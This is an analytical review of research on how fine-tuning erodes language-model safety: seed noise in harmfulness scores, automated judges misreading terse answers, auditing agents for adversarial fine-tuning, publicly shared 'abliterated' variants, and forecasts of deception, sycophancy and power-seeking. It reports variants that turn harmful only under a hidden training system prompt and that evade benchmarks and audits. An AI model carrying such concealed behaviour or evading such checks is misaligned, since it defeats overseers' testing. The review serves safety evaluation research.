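They then sent every saved model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test covering 44 kinds of harm. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a judge model rated as fulfilled. Fine-tuning always raised this score substantially, but the size of the rise varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, one seed gave 0.73 and another 0.82.

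These figures allow a rough estimate of how large a difference must be to count. Five independent draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation between seeds in this case is about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.82-0.73}{2.33} \approx 0.039.$$

Suppose a researcher compares two ways of fine-tuning, with $n$ runs of each. If both are equally harmful, their average scores will differ by more than

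$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

only 5% of the time. This threshold is about 11 percentage points with one run of each and 5 points with five runs. It is a cautious figure, because it comes from the most variable case, and a rough one, because five scores say little about a standard deviation. It also applies only to rates well away from 0% and 100%. A model that refuses nearly everything has little room to vary, so a rise from 1% to 6% could still be real.

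By this standard, the increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten harmful examples is far too large to be chance. It would take several runs on each dataset to confirm the difference between its rates after training on Alpaca (31.8%) and on Dolly (23.9%).

A company that has already trained the variant it will deploy faces only the noise from testing, because it doesn't need to know what another seed would have produced. On 440 prompts, a rate of 0.78 has a standard error of about two points, so two variants with the same true rate would rarely score more than about 5.5 points apart. Someone who predicts a score before training also faces variation between seeds, and both kinds of noise limit how precise any forecast of benign drift can be.

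Testers can remove most of the testing noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most likely next token. Fraser and colleagues still found differences between seeds at that setting. At a more realistic temperature of 0.7, the Llama variants were more harmful on average than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral variants.

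### Variants that contradict themselves

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less consistent. Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama variant scolded the user on one try and wrote xenophobic insults on another.

Varied answers aren't always a sign of inconsistency, since a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, with a single clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. A judge model then sorted the 20 answers into groups so that answers in different groups contradicted each other. If a share $p_k$ of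 the answers falls in group $k$, the measure of inconsistency is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions the model holds. Twenty compatible answers give one position, an even split between two groups gives two, and a split of 18 to 2 gives about 1.4.

Chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. The fine-tuned variants of GPT-4.1, all trained on narrow data, had between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions as the original. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times it was asked who it was, while a variant trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The two least consistent variants also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage may partly explain their inconsistency. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in variants trained on politically slanted economics,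 though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

A misalignment rate alone can't show this problem, because it averages over questions and tries. Testers can find the problem by repeating each question and reporting its results separately.

### Answers that automated judges misread

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a later paper by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at the same Canadian institute, reports a more basic problem. They fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers, then sent each variant 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts from four collections. They classified the responses with Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The table gives the share of responses classified as harmful for three of the models, using the variant with the best accuracy on its task.

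| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| School mathematics with worked solutions | 8.5% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 14.2% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Science questions with one-letter answers | 48.7% | 35.8% | 6.5% |
| True-or-false questions | 5.2% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

Qwen3-8B appeared five times as harmful after training on one-letter answers, but the increase may reflect how Llama Guard labels very short responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that variants trained on one-letter or one-word answers often replied to safety prompts with a single letter or word too. When a user who claimed to have killed a friend asked one variant of Llama-3.1-8B for a guide to destroying the evidence, it answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the answer unsafe. Llama Guard also labelled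 many responses from a Qwen3-4B variant unsafe, though most of that variant's responses were single characters. Llama Guard probably saw few such exchanges in its own training, and a one-letter response leaves it little to judge except the harmful request.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that it would be more appropriate to call these responses safe. They are right about the response itself, since a single letter can't help anyone destroy evidence. But the label would be little evidence that the variant is safe, because the variant may have lost its refusals as well as its ability to write sentences. A one-word answer can also be harmful if it agrees with a prejudice in a yes-or-no question. It would be better to record most such responses as unmeasured.

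The same error can exaggerate the benefit of a defence. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a LoRA variant's weights to preserve safety, cut the share of Qwen3-4B's responses scored as harmful from 48.7% to 4.5% after training on one-letter answers. If many of the original 48.7% were single letters misread as harmful, a method that only restored full sentences would also have appeared to make a large improvement.

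One remedy is to check for coherence before judging safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model. For a response of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q(y_i \mid y_{<i})\Big),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the other model, here GPT-2, gives to each token. Garbled text has high perplexity, but endless repetition is easy to predict and can have low perplexity. That matters for cases like one that Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. Asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs without leaving a record, a variant trained on medical consultations neither answered nor refused. It repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements.

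*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses simple rules that also catch repetition. A response fails if it has fewer than 15 characters, if more than 12% of its letters are outside the Latin script, or if it keeps repeating words. The paper calculates the safety score only from responses that pass and reports the share that passed beside it. These rules would reject "FALSE", but also a plain "No." and most answers in Russian or Chinese. Alternatively, the judge can decide. Its instructions in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) include one label for gibberish and another for gibberish with harmful elements.

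Testers could instead turn the safety prompts into multiple-choice questions, to match what the variant learned to do. They would also need to give the original model the same questions, because requiring a one-letter answer can suppress refusals even without fine-tuning.

### Disagreement between judges and between tests

Scores can lead to opposite conclusions even when a model's answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two judges on variants trained on Alpaca, whose answers are ordinary prose. Llama Guard detects harmful content, while the SORRY-Bench judge measures whether the model did what the user wanted. The SORRY-Bench rates were generally higher, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless general information. As training continued on Llama-3.2-1B, the harmfulness rate often fell while the compliance rate rose.

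The choice of prompts also matters. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on another collection, even though the same judge, Llama Guard, scored the responses to both. Seth and colleagues report a wider gap for a variant of the same model trained on medical data, which refused 79.5% of requests in one test and 22.1% in another. They used a different judge for each test, so the gap could come from either the prompts or the judges.

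A refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful the remaining answers are. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the variants fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original. But one variant wrote kinds of threats and sexual insults that the researchers hadn't seen from the original. OpenAI ran its own safety check on each variant before making it available, so these results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

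Testers can misread a variant's personality in a similar way. Other researchers had described one GPT-4.1 variant as taking on the persona of Adolf Hitler, partly because its answers to questions about itself matched that persona. Graham and colleagues trained a similar variant and found that it was just as likely to give Hitler's name when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked about the model. This suggests that the training made the model bring up Hitler in many contexts, without giving it a consistent identity. The result is also a reason to be cautious about explaining emergent misalignment through personas when the only evidence is a variant's answers about itself.

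### Auditing agents

A variant can behave very differently on inputs outside a test, even if it answers every test prompt coherently and the judge labels every answer correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to find such variants with an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the original model and the variant, and run a benchmark of harmful requests on either. It could also adapt the benchmark to anything suspicious it had noticed, and it then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

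Egler and colleagues ran 20 separate audits on each of eight adversarial and five benign variants of OpenAI models. They then chose a score above which an audit would count as an alarm, balancing missed attacks against false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
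| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, training data and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and it caught each of the eight kinds of attack at least once. The standard benchmark alone was much less effective, because several variants gave few harmful answers unless the auditor questioned them under the right conditions.

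The 1% false-alarm rate is fragile because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign variants. Raising the threshold enough to remove that alarm would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. In a more elaborate and steadier design, a second agent read the reports of ten earlier audits and then investigated further. It detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. Even so, no false alarms in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and the audits covered only five benign variants.

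Attacks are probably rare among real fine-tuning jobs, so even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem for a provider. If one job in 1,000 were adversarial, 100,000 jobs would include 100 attacks. The agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

Some of the false alarms had a factual basis. For example, a variant trained on Alpaca gave the agent a harmful answer to a request that the original model declined. Egler and colleagues counted this variant as benign because nobody had meant to weaken it. A provider might still want to know about the change, so the right false alarm rate depends on whether the audit is meant to catch attackers or to find unsafe models.

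### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

In one audit, the benchmark classed 13 of 300 answers (4.33%) from an adversarial variant as misaligned, compared with 16 of 300 (5.33%) from the original. A difference of three answers is well within what chance would produce. The agent gave the variant a risk score of 6, below the alarm threshold of 9, so the audit missed it. Egler and colleagues had confirmed before the experiment that every adversarial variant gave harmful answers under suitable conditions.

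Equal scores can mislead because each rate is an average over the circumstances in the test. With $d(\pi)$ again standing for the share of the test with circumstances $\pi$, the difference between the variant's rate and the original's is

$$r_d(\theta') - r_d(\theta) = \sum_{\pi} d(\pi)\,\big[p(v \mid \pi, \theta') - p(v \mid \pi, \theta)\big].$$

Circumstances that never occur in the test have $d(\pi)=0$, so they contribute nothing to the total, however much the model's behaviour has changed in them. Even if they made up one test prompt in 1,000, a 90-point rise in the variant's rate of harmful answers on those prompts would raise the total by only 0.09 points. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate of $r_d$ more precise but doesn't test the missing circumstances.

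An audit found that another of the adversarial variants gave harmful answers to 0.67% of the benchmark requests with an ordinary system prompt and to 31.33% with the system prompt from its training data. The low figure accurately measured how the variant behaved with an ordinary prompt.

Changes on individual prompts can also cancel out in the total score. If a fine-tuned model becomes more harmful on ten prompts and less harmful on ten others, its score stays the same. Comparing it with the original model prompt by prompt would reveal these changes, but not changes on prompts outside the test.

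Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to draw it into unfair lending, the share of answers that used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to none. The percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, which would mean that only two refusals disappeared but biased answers rose from 16 to 23. A lender that relied on the general test would have missed this increase in bias, the problem most relevant to its business.

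### Variants that people share publicly

The auditing agent owed much of its success to the training data, but a person who downloads a variant often has only the model and its maker's description. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested publicly shared variants of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 public benchmarks. They used the majority verdict of three judge models. The table shows each variant's scores minus the original model's, in percentage points. Higher scores are better, so a negative number in the last column means that the variant refused more harmless requests than the original.

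| Variant | Safety | Cyber safety | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
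| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Safety scores spanned 20 points among the Llama variants and 32 among the Qwen variants. Both ranges are well above the 11-point threshold for comparing two single runs, although that threshold comes from a different test. The variant with the largest gain in safety also refused far more harmless requests, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse any request.

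A variant's name was a poor guide to how much safety it had lost. The one called "Abliterated", a term for models whose makers say they removed refusal, scored only 1.9 points lower on safety. That difference is within chance, because the safety score weights five benchmarks equally and two of them had only about 100 to 130 test prompts each. The edit may have failed, or the original model may already have done badly on the jailbreaks and injected instructions that make up part of the score.

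Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family, but their average includes the pretrained model, which came before the original model and isn't a variant of it. Without the pretrained model, the average safety loss is 3.1 points, and the average loss in cyber safety falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

Examining the models' internals was not a substitute for testing them. Han and Takahashi extracted the direction associated with refusal from each original model and each variant, then measured how similar each variant's direction was to its original's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the Llama variants, similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. It was only weakly related to the drop in a variant's scores, and Sushi-Coder had one of the largest drops even though its direction was close to the original's.

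Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 variants of four small models on Hugging Face, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to rate how well each maker had documented the work. They then picked a varied selection by hand from the best-documented models, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Because the sample was not random, the averages could overstate or understate the safety of a typical public variant. The spread is more informative, because even a few examples can show that variants of the same original model can differ widely.

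Seth and colleagues cite an audit of public models by Khan and colleagues that also found differences within a model family. Their own experiment helps explain such differences, because they trained every variant with the same method and changed only the model and the data. The average refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 5.6 points after training on mathematics and by 64.5 points after training on code. They ran each combination only once, but the 59-point gap is much too large for the random seed to explain. The type of data alone didn't determine the result, since the same code training lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B by only 0.3 points.

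## Forecasting a fine-tuned model's behaviour before training

Developers can test a fine-tuned model only after training it. A company choosing between ten datasets would have to train and test ten models, and a provider that audits its customers' fine-tuned models finds a bad one only after creating it. Some researchers are therefore trying to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the training data and the original model.

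*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench to measure how well a fine-tuned model's behaviour can be predicted before training. It has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). For each question, the forecaster gives the probability that training one of the models on one of the datasets will make one kind of failure meaningfully more common.

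### How the benchmark counts a failure

For each kind of failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with the help of language models. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, one of which is misaligned. They asked a model every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning, and defined the failure rate as the average share of misaligned choices.

A failure counts as "emerged" only if the increase in this rate is both statistically significant and larger than the model's benign drift. The significance test compares the variant with its original question by question. With 200 questions, it can detect an increase of about half a percentage point, which is too small to matter in practice. To set a higher bar, Chen and colleagues also trained the models on six harmless sets of questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The increase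 must exceed

$$m + Ks,$$

where $m$ is the average change across the six harmless runs and $s$ is the standard deviation of those changes. They chose the multiplier $K$ separately for each model, so that no more than about 5% of harmless results would count as failures. If harmless training raised a model's deception rate by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and $K$ were 3, an increase would have to exceed 1.7 points.

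The rule in effect sets a separate tolerance for each model and kind of failure. The tolerance is close to zero for models that hardly drift, so some tiny changes count as failures. About 15% of the failures that emerged after training on datasets other than the harmless ones were increases of less than one point. When Chen and colleagues required an increase of at least two points, their forecaster's results improved slightly, so its success doesn't depend on these small cases.

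Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples with one subtle flaw in one field, such as sycophantic business advice or deliberately weak coding help. Six are the harmless sets. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and in ten of these, added flawed examples make up 10% to 50% of the data.

The test simulates the situation of a developer who has data on older models and wants to predict how a stronger one will behave. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with nine datasets. Their forecaster learned from 12 weaker models trained on other data, so every test case paired a new model with a new dataset. The failure being tested for emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. These cases come from only 27 fine-tuned variants, each tested for up to 16 kinds of failure. Failures in the same variant tend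 to emerge together, so the test is less informative than 426 independent cases would be.

### Scoring the forecasts

Chen and colleagues score forecasts mainly with two measures. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well the forecasts rank cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

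The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves. If $\hat p_i$ is the forecast for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

so lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two cases in which the failure emerged, and 40% and 10% to two in which it didn't. Pairing each case in which the failure emerged with each in which it didn't gives four comparisons. The forecaster ranks three pairs correctly and gets the 30% and 40% pair the wrong way round, so its AUROC is 0.75. Its Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01)/4, or about 0.21. Halving all four forecasts would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but worsen the Brier score to 0.31.

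### Results on stronger models and new data

The best forecaster combines four signals. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another model uses the report to rate how coherently the data would push a model towards each kind of failure. This supplies two signals: the rating for the failure in question, $\gamma$, and the highest rating for any failure, $B$. The other two are the base rate $\alpha$, which is how often this failure emerged in the training cases, and the original model's own failure rate $b$. A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

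$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b.$$

Each signal is expressed in standard deviations from its average. A case that is average on every signal gets a forecast of 12%. If its base rate is one standard deviation higher, the forecast rises to 27%, and if both ratings of the data are one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. The two ratings are so closely correlated (0.97) that the regression can't separate their effects, so the negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely. Leaving out $\gamma$ makes the forecasts no worse.

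The table compares this forecaster with others on the 426 test cases. The last row is calculated from the share of cases in which the failure emerged.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Regression without reading the data ($\alpha$ and $b$ only) | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier cases | 0.682 | 0.165 |
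| Best prompted model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 | – |
| Models forecasting their own behaviour | 0.448 | – |
| Original model's failure rate alone | 0.410 | – |
| The same 22% forecast for every case | 0.500 | 0.173 |

The failure emerged in only 22% of cases, so a forecaster has to beat the 78% accuracy of always predicting "no change". Giving every case a 22% probability yields a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The 22% rate wasn't known in advance, but using the 25% rate from the training cases gives almost the same score. The best forecaster scored 0.134, which is 23% lower and a modest improvement.

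GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well with the same signals, but its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's. A company could use its rankings to pick the least risky of several datasets, but shouldn't rely on its probabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

On a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the best forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both outcomes, then at the real rate of 22% it would raise about 66 correct alarms and 100 false ones over the 426 cases. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The result therefore doesn't depend on one favourable choice of held-out models and datasets, but performance varies considerably with that choice.

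The five test models were worse than chance at forecasting their own behaviour. This is only weak evidence that models lack special insight into themselves, because these five were less capable than the other prompted forecasters and may be worse at forecasting in general.

Prompted models made better forecasts when their prompts also included the behaviour of weaker models trained on the same data. For three leading models, this raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. Training one small model may therefore improve a forecast with little compute. The small model's behaviour can also be misleading, since training on insecure code reliably misaligned only models above 200 billion parameters in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

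### How much the original model's rate helps

The original model's failure rate predicts whether a failure will emerge after fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.410, below the 0.5 expected by chance, but this figure combines two opposite patterns. Kinds of failure that are more common in original models also emerge more often, because some kinds are easier to produce than others. Within a single kind, however, the models in which the failure emerged had usually started with slightly lower rates.

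Chen and colleagues attribute those lower starting rates mostly to their definition of the outcome, which is based on the increase in a rate rather than its final level. Suppose training brings two models to a deception rate of 12%, one from 3% and the other from 10%, and the threshold is an increase of three points. By this definition, deception has emerged only in the first model, although the two variants are equally deceptive. The final rate is usually what matters for deployment, and the original rate may still predict it well, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

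The original model's rate helps predict increases once the kind of failure is fixed. The regression that used only $\alpha$ and $b$ had an average AUROC of 0.70 within each kind of failure. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every case of one kind, all of that skill came from $b$, the original model's rate. Reading the data raised the average to 0.79.

Chen and colleagues' system ranked failures within a single dataset equally well whether or not it read the data, with an average AUROC of 0.841 in both cases, mostly because the base rates already show which failures are common. They therefore describe the system as mainly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model, so two companies that train different models on the same data would get nearly the same forecast.

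That is a serious limitation, because the same data can affect two models very differently, as Seth and colleagues' code training did. In the benchmark's training cases, the choice of dataset explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model 19% and the kind of failure 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular pairings of model and dataset, along with noise. Better forecasts would probably need to predict part of that 40%, and the original model's failure rate is little help in predicting it.

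### Using forecasts to clean training data

A company could also use the forecaster's signals to remove risky examples before training. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and removed 244 of them. Training on the remaining conversations instead of all 1,000 reduced the average increase in failure rates for all four models tested, but by only 0.04 to 1.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better.

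They also had an AI auditor hold long conversations with the GPT-4.1 variants. On a scale of concern from 1 to 10, the variant trained on filtered data scored 2.91 and the one trained on all the data scored 2.95, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. UltraChat contained little harmful material, so filtering could help only a little. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the forecasts, because they predict multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a variant behaves in conversation.

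### Methods that look inside the model

The forecaster in Chen and colleagues' study reads text and needs no access to a model's weights. Other methods use the weights or activations, which might show how a particular model will respond to particular data. No study has yet compared any of them with the text-based forecaster on the same cases.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure whether fine-tuning changes the weights in directions that matter for safety. They use 100 safe responses to estimate how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in each direction, and collect the results in a table $F$, called the Fisher information matrix. If $\Delta w$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, compressed to a manageable size, the overlap score is

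$$\text{OS} = \Delta w^{\top} F\, \Delta w.$$

Suppose there are only two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 1. A weight change of length 1 would score 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

The overlap score was tested on two small models and seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, risky financial advice and bad medical advice had scores similar to those of openly harmful data, while ordinary datasets scored much lower. The score failed to single out 100 Alpaca examples that look harmless but damage safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

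The overlap score may also reflect the type of dataset more than the harm caused by training on it. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, not far below the 3.86 it reached after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If the mathematics problems had a low overlap score like the other ordinary datasets, the score would not have predicted most of that increase.

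Springer and colleagues call the score predictive, but calculating it requires the weight changes of a finished variant, which a company could simply test. Their theory of why harmless training damages safety is that the path of the weights can curve into the sensitive directions even if training initially avoids them. Under the theory's conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16. Their experiments don't measure this growth. Their conclusion that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness doesn't fit two of their own LoRA variants of Llama, which scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 for the original.

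Gradient tracing, which can be run before training, flags training examples whose gradients are similar to those of harmful answers. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. *Follow the Gradient* tests this method on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. In models already trained on that code, the method ranked insecure examples above matched secure ones with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. Before that training, the figures were close to chance, at 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The method could therefore help explain the misalignment after training, but it would not have predicted it.

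Comparing gradients worked better than having a language model judge the text for finding ordinary-looking examples that weaken refusals. The paper uses a small model that had not yet been trained on Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, to score all 939,343 of its examples by how closely their gradients match those of unsafe answers. Removing the 20% with the highest scores before training reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the same share based on the language model's judgements made little difference. More filtering was not always better, as Llama's rate was 39% when 40% of examples were removed by gradient score, about the same as with no filtering.

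Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested a similar score more directly. They trained one version of a model to be safer and another to be harmful, then scored each harmless-looking example by whether its gradient pointed more towards the harmful version or the safer one. To check the scores, they divided the examples into five groups by risk and trained a separate variant of the model on each group. For Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the attack success rates from the riskiest group to the least risky were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%.

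The rates followed the predicted order in 10 of 12 such experiments. The small differences between the safer groups could be due to chance, but the difference between the safest and riskiest groups is far too large for that. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the data correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. But the scores did not predict the actual attack success rate, which was only 29% in the larger model even for the riskiest group. Someone who wanted a probability or an expected refusal rate would still need to calibrate the scores on variants that have already been fine-tuned.

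Another approach is to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on the training examples, averaged its activations, and added a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answered test questions. They used datasets that change a model's preferences even though the text appears unrelated to those preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite before and after training, alongside the predicted rate.

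| Favourite | Original model | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but greatly underestimated the change, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York. Even the good predictions are hard to trust, because the researchers tried a range of multipliers and reported the best result. Someone who hadn't yet trained the model couldn't know which multiplier was best.

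The same method predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. Its average error was 4.0 percentage points, barely better than the 4.2 points from assuming that the rate would stay at the original 40.75%. The method took about seven minutes of computing for the panda dataset, compared with 42 minutes for the training itself. At that scale, a company would learn more by training the model and testing it.

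### The same data with a different training objective

A forecast based only on the data cannot account for differences in how people train on it. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares training objectives, the quantities that training optimises. Supervised fine-tuning makes the desired response more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes it more likely relative to a rejected response, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two. KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Conditional fine-tuning labels each prompt as safe or unsafe. Inoculation prompting adds requests for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it.

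Each variant was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics with a different objective. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the variants were about equally easy to jailbreak, but from 200,000 tokens on they diverged. After 800,000 tokens, the inoculated variant solved 73.5% of the problems and jailbreaks succeeded against it 9.3% of the time. The ORPO variant had a slightly lower jailbreak rate, 8.7%, but solved only 60.0% of the problems.

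The overall ranking of the objectives is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning and DPO as the most vulnerable, and their rates did rise most steeply under one well-known role-play jailbreak. But averaged over five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, supervised fine-tuning had a rate of 8.5% (±1.2), lower than the 11.5% (±1.6) for KL-regularised training. ORPO had the lowest, at 6.8% (±1.0). On the other three datasets, the averages for the six objectives were within two points of each other.

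The training objective also affected scores on personality tests for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. With 400,000 tokens or more, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting clearly increased the models' agreement with these traits, while ORPO and KL-regularised training did not. The comparison between supervised and KL-regularised training is the most useful, because both used the same examples. DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe responses as rejected examples, so their results reflect this extra information as well as a different objective.

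Springer and colleagues found that the fine-tuning method can matter even more. Fully fine-tuning a Llama model on the 100 risky Alpaca examples raised its harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on the 5-point scale, but LoRA training on the same examples raised it only to 1.18. A forecaster given only the data would assign both variants the same probability. Chen and colleagues' benchmark used one training recipe for each model, so it did not test whether their forecaster could predict the effect of changing the recipe.

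### Conditions the forecasts have not faced

All of the benchmark's results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The effects of reinforcement learning would be harder to forecast from data, because the responses the model learns from don't exist until training begins. A forecaster could read the tasks and the reward rule but would have to guess what the model will try and which attempts will earn a reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, two rewards that looked equivalent at the start had opposite effects on honesty.

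Preference training is an easier next step because the responses exist before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) use interpretability tools to find the concepts that most distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, and treat these concepts as hypotheses about what a model will learn.

An auditor who reads only a sample of a large dataset can miss the bad examples. Hu and colleagues found that even 1% of bad examples can make a model less honest, but an auditor who reads 150 random examples from such a dataset has a 22% chance of finding none of the bad ones ($0.99^{150}$). If only one example in 1,000 is bad, the chance is 86%. The auditor in AlignmentForecastBench can also search for particular words, but choosing useful ones requires some idea of what the problem might be.

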